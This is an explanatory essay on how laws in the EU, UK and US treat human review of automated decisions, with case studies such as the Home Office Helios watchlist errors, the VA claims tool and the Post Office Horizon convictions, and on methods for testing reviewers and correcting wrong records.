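
Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to clarify when an automated decision is necessary for a contract.

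Article 22 applies to decisions that are "solely" automated. Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, a human signature alone does not exempt a decision. If it did, any organisation could easily avoid the article. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) likewise equates "solely" automated with a lack of meaningful human intervention.

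Courts have looked at what reviewers actually did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In such cases, a company that supplies scores cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just because a bank employee is involved at the end of the process.

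In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been unable to get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment (case C-203/22). It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy. The ruling concerns the right of access rather than the quality of review, but an organisation that can explain a score to the person affected can also explain it to a reviewer.

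### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

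The new law defines the long-debated term "solely" automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel rule for law enforcement in the amended Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same words. But the definition leaves the meaning of "meaningful" to guidance. The ICO published draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in March 2026. The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

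Both the EU and UK rules give organisations an incentive to claim that their reviewers are meaningfully involved, because the claim lets them avoid the safeguards for automated decisions. The person affected can rarely check whether it is true. A log of what each reviewer opened, how long the review took and why the reviewer agreed with the system would give a court evidence to test the claim.

### The EU AI Act

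The AI Act places duties on *providers*, who develop an AI system, and *deployers*, who use one. The duties below apply only to "high-risk" systems, except for those in Article 4.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 10 | Providers | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
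| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it |
| 15 | Providers | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions |
| 26 | Deployers | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and use relevant, representative input data where they control it |

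The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

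The amendments left the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26 unchanged but weakened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. Article 4 used to require organisations to do their best to *ensure* a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them to *support* its development, and explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26 will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems once it applies.

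The Act leaves a gap for operators with known errors in their records. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to build and test a system. Article 26 requires live inputs to be relevant and representative, but a set of records can meet that standard even if one family's entry is wrong. The GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data accurate, covered in the next section, applies to that entry.

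Deployers may also lack the information they need for oversight. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on the case of a company that builds recruitment software on another company's language model. If the model's supplier withholds technical details, the company may struggle to prove that its software complies, and the employer using it may struggle to oversee it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review, though "support" in Article 26 of the AI Act could be read to include enough time.

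### Insurance denials in Arizona

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer denies a claim or a request for prior approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including software.

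The Arizona rule requires a qualified person to make the decision and to judge the case separately from the recommendation. It applies only to denials, where a mistake could leave a patient without treatment, so insurers can still automate approvals. The rule sets no minimum review time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 payment requests they denied over two months. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process. A regulator enforcing the Arizona rule would need time records to distinguish a process like the one ProPublica described from an individual review.

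### Ben Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm.

1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
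4. The policies therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
5. They nevertheless make faulty or controversial systems look safe enough to adopt.
6. When such a system causes harm, its vendor and the agency can blame the overseer, who had little control over it.
7. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard.

Experiments on automation bias strongly support the third premise, but results vary with the conditions. The Allegheny hotline workers often decided well despite wrong scores. Green needs only the weaker claim that oversight fails under the conditions that the policies secure, which are often minimal. Washington State, for example, defines "meaningful human review" of facial recognition as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision, without mentioning time or independent information. Green made a similar point about private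 companies when he commented on Google's Gmail spam protection. He said that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

The fifth premise is harder to establish because it depends on what governments would otherwise have done. Some would have rejected a faulty system, but others might have used it without a reviewer. The sixth premise describes a real opportunity, whether or not anyone intends to use it. Flock's advice never to base a stop on an alert alone is sensible, and it also leaves the officers responsible when they stop the wrong driver.

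Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. Under this proposal, the housing office would have to test its reviewers on real records before launch. If they introduced more errors than they corrected, the office could not cite them as a safeguard.

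This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system and can change it. But it takes time, and a test before launch may not predict how the same reviewers will perform two years later with twice the caseload.

### Can better design answer him?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight often fails and try to specify when it works. They judge it by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature alone does not count. They list five preconditions, which the housing office could turn into questions about the family whose birth register query failed.

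| Precondition | Question for the housing office |
|---|---|
| Information is available | Does the file include the school records? |
| The overseer detects it | Does the officer notice that they list four children? |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Does the officer realise that the software counted none? |
| The overseer is able to act | May the officer change the household size? |
| The intervention is feasible | Can the officer do so before the refusal goes out? |

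The framework also distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight has developers look for patterns and repair the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal duties. An officer who keeps finding zeros where the number of children should be can then report the failed queries to someone who can fix them. This partly answers Green's worry about blame, because the organisation has to record who can correct what. When the researchers applied their template to four fields, they found in the hiring example that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

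They have not shown that organisations using the template suffer less harm. They also acknowledge that people are bad at passive monitoring over long periods, that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance, and that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. In those cases, organisations still face Green's question of whether to use the system at all.

Meaningful review may also depend on reviewers' willingness to do it, which the laws barely address. Faas and colleagues held design workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by AI, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, participants asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact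 with other overseers and the AI. The researchers combined these requests with theories of job design to produce 12 considerations for designing oversight software.

This helps explain why someone with full authority might stop using that authority. But the participants made paper prototypes, and the study did not test whether the prototypes helped anyone catch more errors. One approach that participants liked was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are not necessarily the ones the AI got wrong.

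### Testing review with planted errors

A more direct approach is to continually measure whether reviewers catch errors. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends regularly inserting false outputs and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, provided this doesn't affect the staff's performance or the people whose cases they handle. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

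Suppose the housing office plants 60 wrong outputs over three months and its reviewers catch 36. Their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The office should also count the correct outputs that reviewers overturn, as it would when testing a training course. It has to remove the planted cases before any family receives a letter. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since an officer who spots a household listed with 400 members may still miss a record that omits two children.

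Planted errors also make override rates easier to interpret. The EDPS suggests tracking how often staff override a system, but a low rate can mean either good software or inattentive reviewers. If staff rightly override 1% of outputs and catch 90% of planted errors, about 1.1% of the software's outputs are probably wrong. If they catch only 20% of planted errors, the figure is probably about 5%.

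This reply comes closest to meeting Green's demand for evidence, and it can detect a decline that a test before launch would miss. It cannot measure how well staff catch kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant. It also doesn't oblige anyone to act on a bad result, and the checklist is voluntary. The EDPS agrees with Green that oversight cannot make up for a bad system. If software needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, it says, an organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. The checklist also recommends looking for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat, and letting staff halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. The housing office could go further by publishing, before launch, the detection rate below which it will stop issuing automatic refusals.

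## Finding and correcting wrong records after a decision

Reviewers will miss some wrong records, so an operator also needs a way to find and correct them after the decision. The person affected benefits only if every step of the correction succeeds.

1. Someone notices that the record is wrong.
2. That person has a way to report it.
3. The report reaches whoever can change the source record.
4. The correction reaches every copy.
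5. The operator reruns the decisions that relied on the wrong record.
6. The operator tells the people affected.

Suppose the housing office has refused 100 families because of wrong records, and each of the six steps works 90% of the time. Only about 53 of the families (0.9⁶) will get a new decision and hear about it. If one step works only 20% of the time, the number falls to 12, and even if the other five always worked, only 20 families would be helped. The office should look for its weakest step before improving the rest. In Plymouth, for example, the officers noticed the wrong plate entry but had no power to change it.

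### The Helios border system

On 2 October 2024 the UK Home Office launched Helios, which lets border officers search watchlists held in separately maintained systems. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Helios users cannot amend a record and have to ask the owner of the source data to do it, according to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a November 2026 announcement by the ICO, the data protection regulator. Searching the sources directly leaves fewer copies to update, which should help corrections spread, but it makes it more important that officers report errors.

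The Home Office launched Helios without a dedicated channel for reporting errors. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it "virtually impossible" to identify the record to correct. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how.

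A temporary online form followed on 25 October 2025, almost 13 months after the launch. Officers use it to identify cases by reference number, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. By March 2026 they had sent more than 6,500 reports, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

The 87 early requests came to about nine a day, while the form brought in at least 40 a day. Some of the difference may come from a backlog, but it also suggests that staff report far more errors when they have a way to do so. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that records are accurate.

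The summary of the ICO's announcement says that inaccurate data led to people being wrongly detained for additional checks, but the main text mentions only the potential for this. Nobody had complained to the Home Office, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the ICO thinks this may be because the department never told people why officers had stopped them. Failing to tell people about an error also makes later errors harder to find, because travellers are often the first who could notice that their record is wrong.

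### The duty of accuracy

The ICO issued a reprimand, a formal rebuke without a fine, for a breach of Article 5(1)(d) of the UK GDPR. This article requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A parallel rule in the Data Protection Act covers law enforcement.

The duty is to take reasonable steps, so a wrong record is not automatically a breach. The ICO objected to the lack of a process for correcting errors. It dated the infringement from the launch of Helios to the introduction of the form, when thousands of wrong records were still in the system. The ICO also found a breach of Article 25(1), which requires organisations to build data protection into a system from the start. An operator that expects errors should therefore have a working correction channel before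 launch.

The GDPR also gives people rights that match several of the steps. They can have inaccurate data corrected, and can usually restrict its use while the organisation checks a disputed entry. The organisation must normally pass a correction on to everyone it has disclosed the data to. Under Article 5(2), it must also "be able to demonstrate compliance", as the ICO (2024) noted in a case about the electronic tagging of migrants. These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know the record exists.

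Corrections can be slow to take effect. The Home Office's electronic visa system has no stable record of a person's immigration status. It works out the status afresh each time from dozens of databases, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors*. Correcting one database may therefore not be enough. Computer Weekly's *UK data watchdog accused of dragging feet on eVisa investigation* (2026) reports that one man's account showed an expired student visa instead of his new spouse visa for almost half a year. The Information Commissioner's Office found a breach in his case, but it could not say how many similar complaints it had received without searching hundreds of files by hand. The Home Office says that the vast majority of its more than ten million electronic visas work without problems. It received 116,011 enquiries about them between April and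 October 2025, but these did not necessarily all involve errors, and the department has not published an error rate.

### Appeals at Veterans Affairs

Many organisations learn about their errors mainly from appeals. The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays disability benefits and must by law help veterans gather evidence for their claims. In December 2021 it introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that collects medical records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary. It can also order a medical examination if it finds too little evidence. A person then decides the claim, using the summary as a reference.

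The VA counted more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026, according to an investigation by The Beam, an Arizona State University newsroom, published by KSL. The VA tracks these errors only when a veteran appeals, and its published figures do not separate the tool's errors from staff errors.

The VA says there is "no evidence" that the tool is causing errors. It attributes the rise to a fourfold increase between 2020 and 2026 in the number of denials that veterans sent to higher-level review, one route of appeal. Four times the original 66,000 errors is 264,000, so the growth in appeals could explain most of the increase. That would still leave about 25% more errors per appeal, or more if some of the growth came before 2021. The share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back also rose, from 23% to 35%. More appeals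 would not by themselves raise that share, but a change in who appeals or in how strict reviewers are could.

Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. In a 2025 case, the appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's service records. Such cases show that the tool can contribute to errors, but not how often it does.

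To measure the tool's effect, the VA could audit a random sample of claims and compare medical conditions where it introduced the tool with those where it did not. The results might look like these invented figures.

| Errors per 100 audited claims | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with the tool | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Conditions without the tool | 10 | 14 | +4 |

Here the tool would account for two of the six extra errors, if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Measuring errors per claim removes the effect of growth in claims, and auditing a random sample removes the effect of growth in appeals. It would be better to choose at random which eligible claims go through the tool. The VA has limited time for either comparison, because it plans to use the tool for 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

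### Why operators need random audits

In April 2026 a VA official told Congress that the department's accuracy was close to 94%, the highest in two years but below its target of 96%. That figure comes from a sample of both approvals and denials. It could be correct even though reviewers send back 35% of the decisions they see, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision and to have the time, documents or legal help to challenge it.

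| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Share of wrong decisions appealed | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of right decisions appealed | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Total appeals | 710 | 1,180 | 560 |
| Appeals that reveal an error | 34% | 20% | 21% |

Offices A and B are equally accurate, but A looks much worse when judged by the share of successful appeals. Office C makes twice as many errors as either, yet it has the fewest appeals, perhaps because it does not tell families what its records contain. Appeals also don't reveal most errors in people's favour, since a family that got a larger flat because its record listed too many children has no reason to appeal.

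An office can measure its error rate by auditing decisions at random, including approvals and refusals that nobody has challenged. If it audits 400 of 10,000 decisions and finds 24 wrong, its error rate is about 6%, plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. As with any validation sample, the auditors need evidence from outside the file, such as a hospital record that a tool failed to retrieve.

An audit of 400 cases will leave most of the wrong decisions in place, so the office still needs appeals to correct individual cases and reveal unexpected kinds of error. The office can estimate how many wrong decisions its appeals process misses by checking how many of the errors found in the audit had also led to an appeal.

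### The Post Office Horizon convictions

Someone who notices and reports an error may still have to prove it. From 2000 the UK's Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, over shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting software. It had secured more than 700 convictions by 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The Post Office knew Horizon had faults that subpostmasters could not see, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. A High Court judgment in 2019 established that the software was unreliable. In 2024 the government introduced a law to overturn about 900 convictions, including cases brought by other prosecutors, according to Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

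Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Post Office had supported the change. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

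Suppose that 50 branches show a shortfall because of theft and another 50 because of a software fault. Any given shortfall is then equally likely to have either cause, but the presumption that the software works correctly in effect treats the number of faults as zero. A subpostmaster who can see only one branch's accounts has little chance of showing that a fault caused the shortfall.

The presumption was still in place in March 2026. The ministry had asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025. In February 2026 peers proposed bringing back section 69 but withdrew the amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The same month a minister said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", as GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports. Parallel Parliament also records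 the debate of 10 March, in which peers discussed a plan to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. One complained that this would leave the presumption untouched.

### Should the operator have to prove the record right?

The main reason to shift the burden to operators is that they hold the evidence. They can search error logs and compare branches, while a defendant usually cannot. *The Data Bill*, a Computer Weekly article by a member of the House of Lords, adds that software suppliers refuse to promise in their contracts that a product will be free of errors. The present rule can also reward operators for not looking for faults, since they then have none to disclose.

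Ministers from both main parties have replied that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so a change could cause serious delays. Baroness Kidron answered that evidence used so widely should not be above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Debates between Baroness Kidron and Lord Beamish*, 2026). CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, expects that standard forms of proof would soon develop and reduce the extra work, according to its submission *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025).

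The old section 69 would be too broad today, because it could cover every text message. The Ministry of Justice proposes to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude material that a device only records, such as photographs. The reform would therefore probably cover a plate reader's reading of the characters but not its photograph. The ministry would also exclude breathalyser readings, even though software helps to produce them, so the boundary is partly a matter of convenience.

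According to DIGIT, the government has also argued that the Post Office cases went wrong because people deliberately failed to examine and disclose evidence, and that no presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, since a dishonest operator could also give false proof that its system worked. But it would have to make a specific false statement about its fault records, which is riskier than staying silent and easier for a court to check.

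An operator that has to prove its case would need to show that the computer was running properly, where the record came from, and how often such records are wrong. Proof that the software worked would not always be enough. The database that held the Los Angeles plate entry worked as intended, but the entry was wrong. Similarly, a system that gives probabilities, such as a face-matching program, can work as designed and still pick the wrong person.

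Outside the criminal courts, putting the whole burden of proof on the operator also has drawbacks. If the housing office had to prove every disputed entry before acting on it, a dishonest family could delay a decision by disputing an entry that was correct. A reasonable compromise is to ask the family for a specific reason to doubt the entry, such as a child missing from the record, and then require the office to disclose the entry's source and any known faults. The family should not have to explain how the software went wrong. The present English rule is similar in form, but a defendant may need the operator's logs to raise a doubt. The compromise therefore works only if the office gives the family access to the record and its history from the start.

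### Reopening past decisions

Correcting a record does not undo the decisions that relied on it. Before Horizon, some subpostmasters used a program called Capture. In 2024 forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls that the Post Office blamed on users. Flinders reports that campaigners have identified 29 prosecutions, but that no court had overturned a Capture conviction by February 2026. Convicted users have to appeal one by one through the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, and few are likely to have kept documents for more than 25 years. The first case to reach the Court of Appeal is that of Patricia Owen, who was convicted in 1998 of stealing £6,000 and died in 2003.

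The government argues that Parliament intervened over Horizon only after more than 100 successful appeals, and that judges should consider the Capture cases in the usual way. Individual review avoids clearing people who were guilty, but it again puts the burden on the people with the least evidence, and some will die or give up before their cases are heard. Where the same fault could have affected every case, the operator can reduce this unfairness by reopening the cases itself instead of waiting for appeals.

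An operator can find and correct decisions based on wrong records only if it has saved each record as it stood on the day of the decision, the responses from any registers it queried and the version of the software. If the housing office discovers that failed queries to the birth register were stored as zeros, it has to find every decision that used one of these zeros, look up the true number of children and run the decision again. Without the saved information, it would have to contact every family it refused while the fault lasted. The office should tell each affected family in a letter which entry was wrong, what the new decision is and how to challenge it, so that the family can also have the record corrected at any other office that received it.
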